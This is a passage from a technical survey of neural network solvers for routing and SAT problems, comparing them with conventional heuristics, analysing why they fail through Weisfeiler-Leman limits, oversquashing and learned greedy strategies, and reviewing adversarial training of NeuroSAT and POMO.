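DRHG's gap of 1.46% on the medium-sized benchmark maps lies between its gaps on random maps with 1,000 and 10,000 cities, so size alone could explain it. SIL's gap of 2.58% is larger than its gap on random maps of either size, which suggests that structure matters too. LEHD's gap on the benchmark maps is about 15 times its gap on random maps with 1,000 cities. By contrast, random insertion does only slightly worse on benchmark maps than on random ones.

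GenSCO's increase from 0.03% on the random maps to 35.46% on the benchmark maps, apparently the worst in the table, can't be attributed to distribution shift alone. GenSCO and FT2T used 2-opt on the random maps but not on the benchmark maps, so their benchmark results also reflect how much they depend on that final step.

Over all 228 maps, LKH-3 had an average gap of 0.03%, and the best network, DRHG, had 1.71%. Six of the 20 network configurations had a larger average gap than random insertion, and only six completed every map. Ba and colleagues average the gap over the maps that a solver completed, so a solver that fails on the hardest maps can look better than it is. FrontierCO counts a failure as a 100% gap, which can make a solver look worse than it is. A solver with a gap of 5% on nine maps and a failure on the tenth would average 5% under Ba and colleagues' rule and 14.5% under FrontierCO's.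 Ba and colleagues also report the number of solved maps next to each average, which is more informative than either average alone.

LKH-3 had more time than the networks on the largest maps, about four hours on average compared with 50 minutes for DRHG. But extra time doesn't explain its lead, because the fast version in Feng and colleagues' test got within about 1.2% of the shortest tour through 18,512 cities in 5 seconds.

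### Where networks match conventional heuristics

The networks do best when the test instances closely resemble the training instances. Basson and Preux compared PCI, their diffusion-based solver, with LKH-3 on 128 random maps of 1,000 cities from the same distribution as the training maps. They varied the number of steps and parallel attempts for PCI, and the number of runs and attempts per run for LKH-3. For the same total running time, the two solvers had about the same average gap.

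On 76 TSPLIB maps with 100 to 10,000 cities, PCI was about one percentage point behind LKH-3 with the same running time. Its best average gap was 0.83%. Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 10.46% for FT2T on 45 small maps, but they ran it without 2-opt, which PCI applies after every prediction. They also used a graphics card with less memory, which may be why FT2T failed on all the larger maps.

PCI's results were also less consistent on TSPLIB, where the standard deviation of its gap was 1.25 percentage points, compared with 0.14 on random maps with 1,000 cities. The one exception in PCI's favour was fl3795, a map with 3,795 cities, on which it consistently found shorter tours than LKH-3. The time comparison depends on the hardware, since PCI ran on a data-centre graphics card and LKH-3 on a desktop processor.

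If matching training data matters so much, a company could train a network on its own customers. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*. They generated a fixed base map, in most cases with 10,000 locations, and drew 100 of them at random for every training and test instance. The same locations therefore recurred in different combinations, as they would for a delivery company with regular customers. The locations on the base maps were evenly spread, clustered or distorted in various ways. The networks had the same time limit as LKH-3 and HGS, the genetic search program for vehicle routing.

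In vehicle routing, networks beat HGS on one of the seven test sets. This set came from a base map with 10,000 locations, half of them in clusters. The table shows, in percent, how much longer each solver's total routes were than those of HGS, so a negative number means shorter routes. SGBS adds beam search to POMO and keeps adjusting the network's weights while it solves an instance.

| Time per instance | POMO | SGBS | NeuOpt | BQ | LKH-3 |
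|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | −2.56 | −2.56 | 6.09 | 6.15 | 0.58 |
| 5 s | −3.93 | −2.54 | 0.36 | 3.16 | 0.38 |
| 50 s | −3.94 | −4.22 | −1.97 | 3.05 | 0.22 |

There is reason to doubt these results. LKH-3 and HGS are different programs, and after 50 seconds their routes differed in length by only 0.22%. If SGBS found routes 4.22% shorter, both heuristics missed the best solutions by about the same amount on instances with only 100 customers. Ba and colleagues report that HGS was on average only 0.29% worse than the best known solutions on 99 standard vehicle-routing instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. It is at least as likely that the programs set up the instances differently, for example in rounding or vehicle capacity. An exact solver could have settled the question for some of these instances, but Thyssens and colleagues didn't use one. They also evaluated each model only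 once.

On the other six vehicle-routing sets, HGS beat every network at every time limit. For the travelling salesman problem, a network won only once, when BQ beat LKH-3 by 0.01% on one set with a 0.7-second limit.

Training on the exact base map gave no consistent advantage. Thyssens and colleagues trained two versions each of POMO, SGBS and NeuOpt, one on instances from the base map and one on fresh instances from the general distribution behind it. The version trained on the base map did better in only 13 of 24 comparisons. On the evenly spread map, POMO's gap for the travelling salesman problem was 1.22% after training on the base map and 0.14% after training on the general distribution. Training on a company's own data might still help if its customers are laid out very differently from those in standard training maps. The experiment didn't test that case, because both versions trained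 on the same general kind of map.

### Routes that break the rules

Tests so far mostly measure the length of valid routes. Masking guarantees a valid tour in the plain travelling salesman problem, but it can't always enforce the additional limits on real deliveries.

A limit on each vehicle's load is easy to enforce if the number of vehicles is unlimited. If a vehicle can carry 10 units and already has 7, the program masks every customer who needs more than 3. When no remaining order fits, the vehicle returns to the depot and another one starts. With a fixed number of vehicles, this masking can fail. Suppose two vehicles have to deliver orders of 6, 5, 5 and 4 units. The orders fit exactly as 6 + 4 and 5 + 5, but if the network puts 5 and 4 on the first vehicle, the remaining 11 units don't fit on the second.

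Time windows cause the same problem. Suppose customers P and Q live 5 minutes from the depot in opposite directions, and P needs a delivery within 20 minutes and Q within 12. The van can reach either one in time, so a mask that checks only the next stop allows both. If the network chooses P, the van reaches Q after 15 minutes, which is too late. Visiting Q first would meet both deadlines. Looking one step further ahead would avoid this mistake, but with many customers, no fixed number of steps is always enough. Even deciding whether any route meets all the time windows is NP-complete.

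The large benchmarks mostly leave out such limits. Feng and colleagues removed the maximum route length from eight of their vehicle-routing instances, and Ba and colleagues included only instances without limits on route duration or the number of routes. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a network will return valid routes when time windows or a fixed fleet apply.

FrontierCO shows that networks can fail to return any valid answer. LEHD had a gap of 1.97% on vehicle-routing instances with 200 to 483 customers, but it found no valid solution within the hour for any of ten instances with 3,000 to 30,000 customers. Another problem in the benchmark requires choosing a fixed number of warehouses and assigning customers to them without exceeding any warehouse's capacity. Feng and colleagues tested three methods in which a network guides a conventional solver. On the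 12 largest instances, with more than 10,000 possible locations, none found a valid solution, while the best conventional heuristic had an average gap of 0.32%.

Some solvers deliberately violate constraints while they search. NeuOpt, for example, allows a vehicle to be overloaded temporarily, because going through invalid routes can lead to a better valid one. This is safe as long as the program returns only routes that pass a final check. Checking the load and time windows requires going along each route only once.

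If a network outputs only yes or no, its answer can't be checked this way. Skenderi and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network classified graphs as colourable with fewer colours than they need. Their benchmark therefore counts only complete solutions, not yes-or-no answers.

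## Why do the networks fail on some instances?

Researchers have blamed the failures on the training data, instances that a GNN cannot tell apart, bottlenecks in message passing, too few message-passing rounds, and the search strategy that training produces. Each explanation predicts failures on particular instances, so experiments can test it. Attacks misled NeuroSAT on formulas no larger than its training formulas, so growing size cannot explain those errors. The difficulty of the formulas is also not the only reason for failure, because the simple local search FMS solved almost all the satisfiable 4-SAT formulas in the random benchmark, while the networks solved at most two thirds of them.

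### Which instances can a generator label?

Many networks learn from instances with known answers, so training them requires a way to produce both. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) considers generators that turn random bits into an instance and its correct yes-or-no answer in polynomial time. It proves that, for any NP-hard problem, the instances from such a generator form a strictly easier problem if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe. In an NP problem, every yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in a coNP problem, every no answer does.

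In this argument, the random bits used to generate a formula are short evidence for its label, because anyone can rerun the generator on them and get the same formula and label. Every instance the generator can produce therefore has such evidence, whether its answer is yes or no. If deciding these instances were NP-hard, a fast translation would turn every unsatisfiable formula into a generated instance labelled "no". The bits that generate that instance would then be a short proof that the original formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP.

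A fast generator might pick an assignment and draw only clauses that the assignment satisfies, or it might hide a small contradiction among random clauses. Selsam and colleagues' dataset with three small contradictions was made the second way. Changing labelled formulas in ways that keep the labels correct doesn't avoid the limit, because the evidence for a label can include a record of the edits.

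The theorem is a weak explanation of the networks' actual failures. "Easier" means only "not NP-hard", and such a problem can still be hard in practice. Factoring whole numbers, for example, also has short evidence for both answers, yet RSA encryption relies on its being hard. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the usual training sets, because NeuroSAT's generator runs an exact solver after every clause and ConvTSP's labels come from Concorde, and neither has a polynomial time limit. In practice, training instances stay small because researchers can label only those that an exact solver finishes. The theorem can't explain errors on formulas with 40 variables either, since an exact solver labels those in a moment.

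Biased labels can't explain failures in networks trained without labels. QuerySAT computes its loss from the formula and POMO computes tour lengths from the map, so their generators don't have to supply solutions, and a program that draws clauses at random can produce any formula. Such a program will rarely produce a formula that resembles a chip design, however. Skenderi and colleagues trained both of their networks without labels, and both still fell far short of FMS on 4-SAT.

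### Formulas that an ordinary GNN cannot tell apart

A network can't answer two formulas differently if its computation gives the same result for both. The *Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test* shows when this happens. It gives every node a colour and repeatedly refines it:

$$\chi^{\ell}(v) = \Big(\chi^{\ell-1}(v),\ \{\!\{\chi^{\ell-1}(w) : w \in N(v)\}\!\}\Big)$$

The new colour of node $v$ combines its old colour with the colours of its neighbours $N(v)$, counting repeats. On formula graphs, the test treats clause links and negation links separately. It stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes. The test is equivalent to message passing that loses no information, so no amount of training lets an ordinary GNN separate nodes or graphs that the test cannot.

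The pair of three-variable formulas from the first section comes from Peltonen and Wattenhofer. Both formulas require $x_1 = x_3$ and $x_1 \neq x_2$. The satisfiable one adds $x_2 \neq x_3$, and the unsatisfiable one adds $x_2 = x_3$. In both, every literal occurs in exactly two clauses and every clause has two literals. Each literal is therefore connected to two clauses and its negation, so after one round all literals still share a colour, as do all clauses, and further rounds change nothing. NeuroSAT therefore computes the same vote for both formulas and misclassifies one of them.

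The two formulas differ in how their clauses connect the literals. In the satisfiable formula, the literals form a single ring of six: $x_1, \neg x_3, \neg x_2, \neg x_1, x_3, x_2$ and back to $x_1$. Each neighbouring pair needs a true literal, so making every other literal true, three in all, satisfies the formula. In the unsatisfiable formula, the literals form two rings of three. Each ring needs at least two true literals, so the formula needs four, but three variables give only three. To tell the formulas apart, a node would have to measure the length of its ring, which it can't do when all its neighbours look alike.

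Whole families of formulas can look the same to an ordinary GNN. Peltonen and Wattenhofer call a formula 3-regular if every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. They proved that SAT remains NP-complete for these formulas, and the WL test cannot separate any two of them with the same number of variables. An ordinary GNN therefore gives the same answer for all 3-regular formulas with the same number of variables.

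Stronger versions of the test, called $k$-WL, colour groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes. Some GNNs match their power but need much more computation. Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that for every $k$, there are two 3-SAT formulas that $k$-WL cannot tell apart, although only one is satisfiable. The number of variables and clauses in each formula is proportional to $k$.

Their formulas encode the problem of giving directions to the links of a graph so that every node has an even number of outgoing links. Take four nodes, A to D, with all six links between them. Directing A to B, B to C, C to A, and all three to D gives the nodes 2, 2, 2 and 0 outgoing links, so this formula can be satisfied. In the "twisted" version, one link must count as outgoing at both of its ends or at neither. The outgoing links then add up to 7 or 5, and four even numbers cannot have an odd sum, so the twisted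 formula cannot be satisfied. Every small part of the two formulas looks the same, and only the total number of outgoing links differs. For the theorem, Peltonen and Wattenhofer use large, sparse graphs that stay well connected when a few nodes are removed.

Setting some variables first doesn't necessarily help. If $k$-WL cannot separate two formulas, then however up to $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor - 1$ variables of one formula are set, there are matching values for the other that keep the ordinary WL test from separating the two. Combined with the theorem, this means that an ordinary GNN may still be unable to tell a satisfiable remaining formula from an unsatisfiable one after a fixed fraction of the variables is set. Peltonen and Wattenhofer mention QuerySAT as a solver that sets variables in sequence. The limit doesn't strictly apply to it, because it uses random numbers, which can break ties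 that the WL test cannot.

### Random formulas are distinguishable, many industrial ones are not

To find out how often this matters, Peltonen and Wattenhofer ran the WL test on satisfiable formulas. They then added clauses forcing all literals of the same colour to have the same value, because an ordinary GNN has to give such literals the same output. If the enlarged formula has no solution, the GNN cannot produce a satisfying assignment for the original, however it is trained.

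| Source of formulas | Formulas tested | Beyond an ordinary GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, up to about 5,000 variables | 2,149 | 0 |
| Finding $k$ mutually linked nodes in a random graph | 2,100 | 41 |
| SAT Competition, 2020–2025 | 448 | 214 |
| of which scheduling | 35 | 28 |
| of which circuit multipliers | 11 | 11 |
| of which argumentation | 16 | 0 |

On random 3-SAT, three rounds of the test are almost always enough. The first records how often each literal occurs, the second adds little because every clause has three literals, and the third records how often the other literals in each clause occur. Competition formulas often need many more rounds, and for 48% of them no number is enough. Another 72 had no result after an hour. The competition set includes puzzles built to be difficult as well as industrial problems, and it leaves out files over 10 MB, so the 48% is not an estimate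 for industrial formulas in general.

Some failures come from symmetry. Suppose two nodes of a graph both link to every member of a group but not to each other. Either node can join the group, but not both, and a network that gives them the same output must include both or neither. For formulas, the simplest remedy is to give the literals random starting states. This may help on symmetric formulas, but when Li and colleagues tried it on random ones, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That fits the table, since random formulas have few symmetries. Symmetry therefore explains little of what went wrong on random formulas, including NeuroSAT's errors under attack, unless the attack's edits happened to create symmetries. It hardly matters for tours, because coordinates give nearly every city a different starting state.

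A network must be able to tell literals apart to find a solution, but this isn't sufficient. Random 4-SAT formulas are hard for networks even though their literals should be easy to tell apart.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that the existence of such indistinguishable pairs is unrelated to SAT being NP-hard. SAT restricted to formulas whose graphs can be drawn without crossing links is NP-complete, yet 4-WL distinguishes every such formula from all others. Having a different colouring for every formula doesn't reveal which of them are satisfiable. Some indistinguishable formulas are also easy to solve. The ring formulas have two literals per clause, so computers can solve them in polynomial time, and anyone who knows where the even-direction formulas come from can solve them by counting links. An ordinary GNN can fail on an easy formula because of its symmetry, and can also fail on a hard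 formula that it distinguishes from all others.

### Do long-range messages get lost?

Each node stores its state in a list of fixed length (128 numbers in NeuroSAT), but the number of nodes that influence it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In random 3-SAT with 4.2 clauses per variable, a literal occurs in 6.3 clauses on average, each with two other literals. Its state therefore depends on about 13 other literals after one round, 160 after two and, if the formula is large enough, 2,000 after three. In 4-SAT with 9.4 clauses per variable, the numbers are about 56, 3,200 and 180,000. The loss of information from compressing the influence of so many nodes into a fixed-length list is called *oversquashing*.

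Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, connects oversquashing to the density of a formula through *curvature*, a measure of how much of a bottleneck each link is. For a link between a literal that occurs in $d$ clauses and a clause with $k$ literals, with $d$ and $k$ at least 2, the curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{d} + \frac{2}{k} - 2$$

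plus a correction for short cycles, which are rare in large random formulas. Negative curvature means that the two ends have many other neighbours and few shortcuts between them, so a lot of information has to cross a single link. With $k = 3$ and $d = 7$, $\kappa$ is about −1.05. With $k = 4$ and $d = 20$, it is −1.4. Skenderi proved that the curvature approaches $2/k - 2$ as the density grows and 0 as the density shrinks. Longer clauses and higher densities both make it more negative.

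This fits the benchmark, where networks fell much further behind FMS on 4-SAT than on 3-SAT. But the step from curvature to lost messages relies on a theorem by Jake Topping and colleagues about links with a curvature close to −2. The limit is −1.33 for 3-SAT and −1.5 for 4-SAT, however dense the formula becomes, so for the formulas in the experiments the argument is a plausible analogy, not a proof.

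In one experiment, Skenderi changes the test formulas after training. A program repeatedly finds the link with the most negative curvature and adds new links around it. NeuroSAT and a simpler GNN were then tested on these "rewired" formulas without retraining. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over five runs.

| Test formulas | NeuroSAT, original | NeuroSAT, rewired | Simpler GNN, original | Simpler GNN, rewired |
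|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 69.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| 4-SAT | 43.6 | 68.6 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| NeuroSAT's type (SR) | 73.4 | 90.2 | 47.0 | 69.6 |
| Imitation of industrial structure | 74.6 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

These gains don't show that bottlenecks cause the failures, because linking a literal to a clause also adds it to the clause, which makes the clause easier to satisfy. A random assignment violates a four-literal clause half as often as a three-literal one. Skenderi acknowledges that rewiring changes the constraints. The rewired formulas may be easier for every solver, and running FMS on them would show whether they are. A better experiment would add links only for passing messages and check the resulting assignments against the original formula.

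Skenderi also compared NeuroSAT's error rate with a score based on curvature. Over the four datasets, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.32 for clause density. But that correlation comes almost entirely from the 4-SAT dataset, where the error rate was 56%, against 25–31% for the others, and the score was about five times as high. Over the other three datasets, the correlation is about −0.92, so a higher score goes with fewer errors. Giving the network the curvature of each link as an extra input did not consistently improve its results. Oversquashing may well contribute to failures on dense formulas, but no experiment so far separates its effect from the difficulty of the formulas themselves.

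### Are the networks too shallow?

A network that runs the same number of rounds on formulas of every size is a local algorithm, because it sets each variable using only nearby parts of the formula. In 2023 David Gamarnik applied a known barrier for local algorithms, the *overlap gap*, to GNNs. Some random problems have this gap, meaning that any two good solutions agree on either most variables or relatively few. For example, they might agree on more than 90% or fewer than 60%, but never on a share in between.

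Suppose a local algorithm solves a random formula, and we then replace the clauses one at a time until the formula is completely new. Each replacement changes only a few values in the algorithm's output. The final output agrees with the first solution on few variables, because the two formulas are unrelated, so the agreement must pass through, say, 75%. If the gap also holds between solutions of formulas along this path, no solution has that level of agreement with the first one, so the algorithm must have failed there. Every formula on the path is an ordinary random formula, so the failures are not confined to unusual cases. For random $k$-SAT, the proofs cover only long clauses, not 3-SAT.

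The barrier to local algorithms no longer applies when the number of rounds grows with the formula. Each round reaches about 13 new literals per literal, so after roughly four rounds a change to one clause can affect every variable in a 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables. Skenderi and colleagues used two rounds per variable, which is far more than four, so locality can't explain the failures in their benchmark. Networks in which every city attends to every other aren't local even after one round. The overlap gap also rules out non-local algorithms whose output changes only gradually with the input, but whether trained networks with many rounds are that stable is an open question.

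A related idea is that the networks fail because the solutions are scattered. In large random 3-SAT formulas, the solutions split into a huge number of separate clusters at a density of about 3.93. NeuroSAT stops working just below that density, which fits this idea. But QuerySAT and FMS still work at densities well above it, so clustering by itself evidently doesn't stop a simple search.

Too few rounds did contribute to earlier failures, since NeuroSAT solved more of the larger formulas when it ran for longer.

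### What the SAT networks learned to do

The greedy behaviour that Li and colleagues observed in trained SAT networks most resembles that of GSAT, a local search that always flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses violated. Unlike GSAT, which flips one variable at a time and breaks ties at random, the networks change many variables at once and can get stuck.

Getting stuck in this way is easy. The formula

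$$(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge(x_1 \vee \neg x_2)\wedge(\neg x_1 \vee x_2)$$

has one solution, in which both variables are true. If both are false, one clause is violated, and flipping either variable still leaves one violated. GSAT flips one at random anyway, and its next flip solves the formula. A method that moves only when the number of violated clauses falls stays where it is. FMS accepts sideways moves, so it escapes too.

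There is little evidence that the networks fail mainly because they lack randomness. Li and colleagues found that random starting states made almost no difference, although these add randomness only once. Mojžíšek and colleagues randomised part of the assignment repeatedly and found that extra message rounds helped more.

Clause learning would be another way to escape a trap, but training doesn't seem to produce it. Li and colleagues tried to teach it by training networks to have similar internal states for a formula with and without a solver's learned clauses. Accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point. Duan and colleagues reported large gains from a similar method, but they used only 100 labelled formulas, compared with 160,000 for Li and colleagues, so the method may mainly make up for a shortage of data.

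### What the routing networks learned to do

For tours, researchers can go further by changing a network's internal states and measuring the effect on the route. Askari and colleagues did this with POMO, the attention model and LEHD, all trained on maps of 100 evenly spread cities. Each network built one tour per map by greedy decoding, without local search or rotated copies. The shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself, and it visits the cities on the outer boundary in their order around it, so researchers can find mistakes without an exact solver by checking whether a tour breaks either rule. The table shows results on maps with evenly spread cities.

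| Network | Gap, 100 cities | Crossings per tour, 100 cities | Gap, 1,000 cities | Crossings per tour, 1,000 cities | Boundary order wrong, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 4.35% | 0.20 | 34.82% | 11.93 | 7% |
| POMO | 0.85% | 0.06 | 51.84% | 155.64 | 32% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 0.03 | 3.21% | 4.24 | 48% |

2-opt repairs network tours so well partly because every crossing it removes shortens the tour. But crossings explain only some of the excess length. The attention model's tours through 1,000 cities had few crossings and nearly always visited the boundary cities in the right order, yet they were still 35% too long.

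Askari and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the order in which the networks visit cities. POMO tends to sweep clockwise between the edge and the interior of the map, and the attention model does the same anticlockwise. Both networks compute the states of all cities once, and a small final stage then picks the cities one by one. LEHD updates the states at every step, and its choices depend more on nearby cities.

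A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states to find out what information they contain. On maps with 100 cities, a probe on LEHD's states predicted the city that LEHD would visit two steps later with 86% accuracy, and three steps later with 58%. For POMO and the attention model, accuracy fell sharply beyond the next city. When LEHD's next choice was not the nearest city, the probe was still right 68% of the time at two steps, so its accuracy doesn't come only from LEHD going to the nearest city.

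Information in a state may not influence the network's choices, so Askari and colleagues also changed the states directly. They took LEHD's second-choice route and altered only the states of cities two to five steps along it. This shifted LEHD's preference for the next city towards that route, while changes in random directions did not. Moving the cities themselves closer together along the second-choice route had a similar effect on LEHD and a much smaller one on POMO. POMO thus takes little account of how a choice will affect the route's length a few steps later. Greedy decoding ended up with the 20 km road in the five-city example for the same reason.

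The habit also makes the networks sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Askari and colleagues rotated each map to six angles and measured the difference between the best and worst gap. On clustered maps of 100 cities, this difference averaged 2.4 percentage points for LEHD, 11.6 for POMO and 80.0 for the attention model. POMO usually solves eight flipped and rotated copies of each map, which hides part of this sensitivity.

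The training data affect how a network builds its tours. After retraining on clustered maps, POMO moved back and forth within one cluster before going on to the next. Its gap on evenly spread maps of 1,000 cities fell from 51.8% to 37.0%, but on such maps with 100 cities it rose from 0.85% to 3.18%. LEHD's gap on the large maps also fell, from 3.21% to 1.76%. POMO trains without labels, so the theorem about labelled generators does not apply to it, but its training data still matter a great deal.

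A network's states can also contain information about the effects of small changes to an instance. In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) trained small predictors on the states of RRNCO, the network for realistic asymmetric distances, to rank which stop to drop from a route or which road's closure would lengthen it most. On most of these tasks, they did better than predictors without access to those states. The training answers came from re-solving each changed instance with a conventional heuristic, so the results don't show that RRNCO adapts its own routes well to such changes.

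### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Explanation | Errors after small, chosen changes | Errors on larger instances | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast generators label only an easier problem | No | Possible in principle | A theorem, but networks trained without labels fail too |
| The network cannot tell instances apart | Unlikely on random formulas | Structure matters more than size | A theorem and a direct test on 448 competition formulas |
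| Messages get lost in bottlenecks | Untested | Density and clause length matter more than size | Correlations, and an experiment that also changes the formulas |
| The number of rounds is fixed | No | Yes | A theorem for some problems, and gains from extra rounds |
| Training produces a rigid or greedy strategy | Plausible, untested | Yes for tours, plausible for SAT | Interventions for tours, observation for SAT |

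The learned strategy is the best candidate explanation for failures after small changes to an instance. An attack that removes literals leaves fewer solutions, so a greedy search can get stuck in more places. This would also explain why NeuroSAT needed more rounds on the few attacked formulas that it still solved. Similarly, POMO's sweep suits evenly spread cities better than the clusters that the attack on it probably creates. But Li and colleagues tracked violated clauses only on clean formulas, and Askari and colleagues analysed maps from fixed distributions. Repeating these analyses on adversarial instances would show whether the same strategies cause those errors.

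## Does training on hard instances make the networks more reliable?

If an attack finds instances on which a network fails, an obvious remedy is to train the network on them, which is called *adversarial training*. This made POMO highly resistant to the attack used in training but helped NeuroSAT only a little. On other instances, it can improve or worsen performance, depending mostly on what else is in the training data.

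### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average error on clean instances. Adversarial training reduces the average error on the worst allowed changes to them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde I \in G(I,Y)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde I),\tilde Y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the instances the attack finds. The two steps alternate because the network's weak points change as its weights change.

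The attack makes training take much more computation. The full attack on NeuroSAT takes 500 steps, so one adversarial formula requires about as much computation as 500 clean ones.

Training on a changed instance also requires its correct answer or a substitute. Geisler and colleagues use sound changes, so they already know the answer. Zhou and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which needs only the lengths of the network's own tours. They also point out that a popular method from image recognition, training a network to give similar outputs for a clean and an altered image, doesn't carry over because changing an instance can change its correct answer.

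### NeuroSAT improves a little

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for 60 epochs, followed by 10 more in which 5% of the formulas were adversarial. During training, the attack could change only 1% of the literals in satisfiable formulas, because larger changes harmed the network. For comparison, they trained another network in the ordinary way on 10% more formulas. The table shows accuracy in percent. The attacks in the test had the full 5% budget.

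| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, clean | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables, clean | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables, clean | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Random 3-SAT | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| SATLIB, a public benchmark collection | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

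Adversarial training helped under attack, but 54% is close to the 50% that a program would get by always answering "unsatisfiable", and 44.4% is below it. The small gains on clean formulas are consistent with the argument that a network can become more robust without losing accuracy. The lower figure on SATLIB is not evidence of harm, because these three results have uncertainties of 2 to 5 percentage points.

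The gains also took a lot of computation. If the attack ran for its full 500 steps, each of the 10 extra passes took about as much as 26 ordinary ones. For clean accuracy, training on more ordinary data is probably a better use of that computation, because Li and colleagues' NeuroSAT reached 96.0% on formulas of this type and size after training on far more of them.

The adversarial formulas are hard only for the network. Geisler and colleagues ran two conventional solvers, Glucose and MiniSat, on 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables. Both solved the attacked unsatisfiable formulas between two and seven times as fast as the clean ones. On satisfiable formulas, the attack made little difference to Glucose and slowed MiniSat somewhat. Adversarial training therefore repairs one network's weak points rather than teaching it to solve harder problems.

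### POMO resists the attack it trained on

Zhou and colleagues got a much larger effect with POMO, the network that builds tours city by city. They continued training it on maps that the coordinate attack had altered, using 5 million maps for 100 cities and 2.5 million for 200. They also tested their own collaborative method and one by Zhang and colleagues, which mixes clean and adversarial maps and gives harder maps more weight. The table shows the average gaps in percent. Each network faced an attack based on its own weights, and where there are three networks, the program keeps the shortest of their tours.

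| Training | Networks | 100 cities, clean | 100 cities, attacked | 200 cities, clean | 200 cities, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.144 | 35.803 | 0.736 | 63.477 |
| Adversarial maps only | 1 | 0.365 | 0.330 | 2.151 | 1.154 |
| Adversarial maps only | 3 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 1.884 | 1.011 |
| Clean and adversarial maps | 3 | 0.135 | 0.316 | 0.683 | 1.273 |
| Collaborative | 3 | 0.118 | 0.217 | 0.614 | 0.952 |

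Plain adversarial training reduced the gap under attack by a factor of about 100, but it more than doubled the gap on clean maps.

After plain adversarial training, POMO did better on attacked maps than on clean ones, so the attacked figures don't measure its worst case. A true worst case can't be easier than the clean map, because an attacker could leave the map unchanged. This attack moves the cities once and keeps the result, even if the new map is easier. The 0.330% therefore shows only that a single step no longer finds maps that POMO solves badly, and a longer search might still find some.

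### Dividing the maps among three networks

The collaborative method starts with three copies of the trained POMO and lets them specialise. At each training step, the program takes 64 clean maps and attacks each of the three networks on all of them, which gives 192 adversarial maps. It makes another 64 by attacking whichever network currently finds the shortest tour of each map. The program keeps only the shortest tour, so misleading either of the other two networks would not change the result. With a single attack step, as in the main experiments, this only repeats the attack on the best network with different random choices.

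All three networks then solve all 320 maps. A small extra network, the router, receives the maps and the tour lengths and scores every map for every network. Each network trains on the 64 maps that the router scored highest for it, so one map can train several networks or none. Fixing the number at 64 prevents one strong network from being assigned most of the maps while the others learn little.

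The router learns by reinforcement, and its reward for a map is the reduction in the length of the best tour found by any of the networks. Suppose three networks' tours of a map are 52, 56 and 62 km long. If a training step shortens the third to 54 km, the best tour is still 52 km, so the reward is zero. If the step had shortened it to 51 km, the reward would have been 1. The router is therefore not rewarded for making every network good on every map. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one network came to do best on clean maps and another on adversarial ones. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the router worsened performance more than removing the attack on the best network.

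The program discards the router after training but still has to run all three networks on every new map, which triples the computation. Training for 100 cities took 85 hours, compared with 32 hours for three networks trained separately on adversarial maps. The longer training doesn't explain the advantage, because separate networks trained for about the same time still had a gap of 0.246% on clean maps. LKH-3 still finds better tours, with a gap of 0.002% on the 1,000 maps that misled the original POMO, compared with 0.236% for the three networks, which needed only about 18 seconds.

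### Where the loss on clean maps comes from

Geisler and colleagues' no-trade-off argument assumes a network that can represent a perfect solver. Zhou and colleagues attribute POMO's worse results on clean maps to a lack of capacity, but their test gives this explanation little support. They trained a larger network, with 3.64 million weights instead of roughly a million, then continued training it on adversarial maps. Its gaps were 0.335% on clean maps and 0.406% on adversarial ones, about the same as the ordinary-sized network's.

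The choice of training maps seems to matter more. Plain adversarial training replaces the clean maps with adversarial ones, so the network gradually loses its fit to the clean maps. Among the methods with three networks, mixing in clean maps cut the gap on clean maps from 0.255% to 0.135% but raised the gap under attack from 0.243% to 0.316%. This trade-off is small on maps with 100 cities. The collaborative method improves on both figures partly by giving the two kinds of map to different networks, which hides the trade-off within each network.

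Much of the benefit also comes from having three tours to choose from. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with MatNet and the attack that halves distances. Adversarial training of a single MatNet raised its optimality gap on clean instances from 0.784% to 0.817%. Three separately trained copies together had a gap of 0.299%, and the collaborative method lowered it only slightly further, to 0.246%.

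### Do the gains carry over?

A network that has learned to resist one attack could still fail on other instances. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took the networks trained on 100-city maps and ran them on different kinds of map. One kind is made by rotating a random group of cities around the corner of the map, and another by pushing cities away from a random point to leave a hole. The table shows the average gaps in percent. For the artificial maps, it compares one ordinary POMO network with three networks for each of the other methods. The last two rows average the individual results for 39 TSPLIB maps with 100 to 1,002 cities.

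| Test maps | Ordinary | Adversarial maps only | Clean and adversarial | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 50 cities | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| With a hole, 100 cities | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.107 | 0.084 |
| Even, 200 cities | 1.658 | 2.362 | 1.414 | 1.383 |
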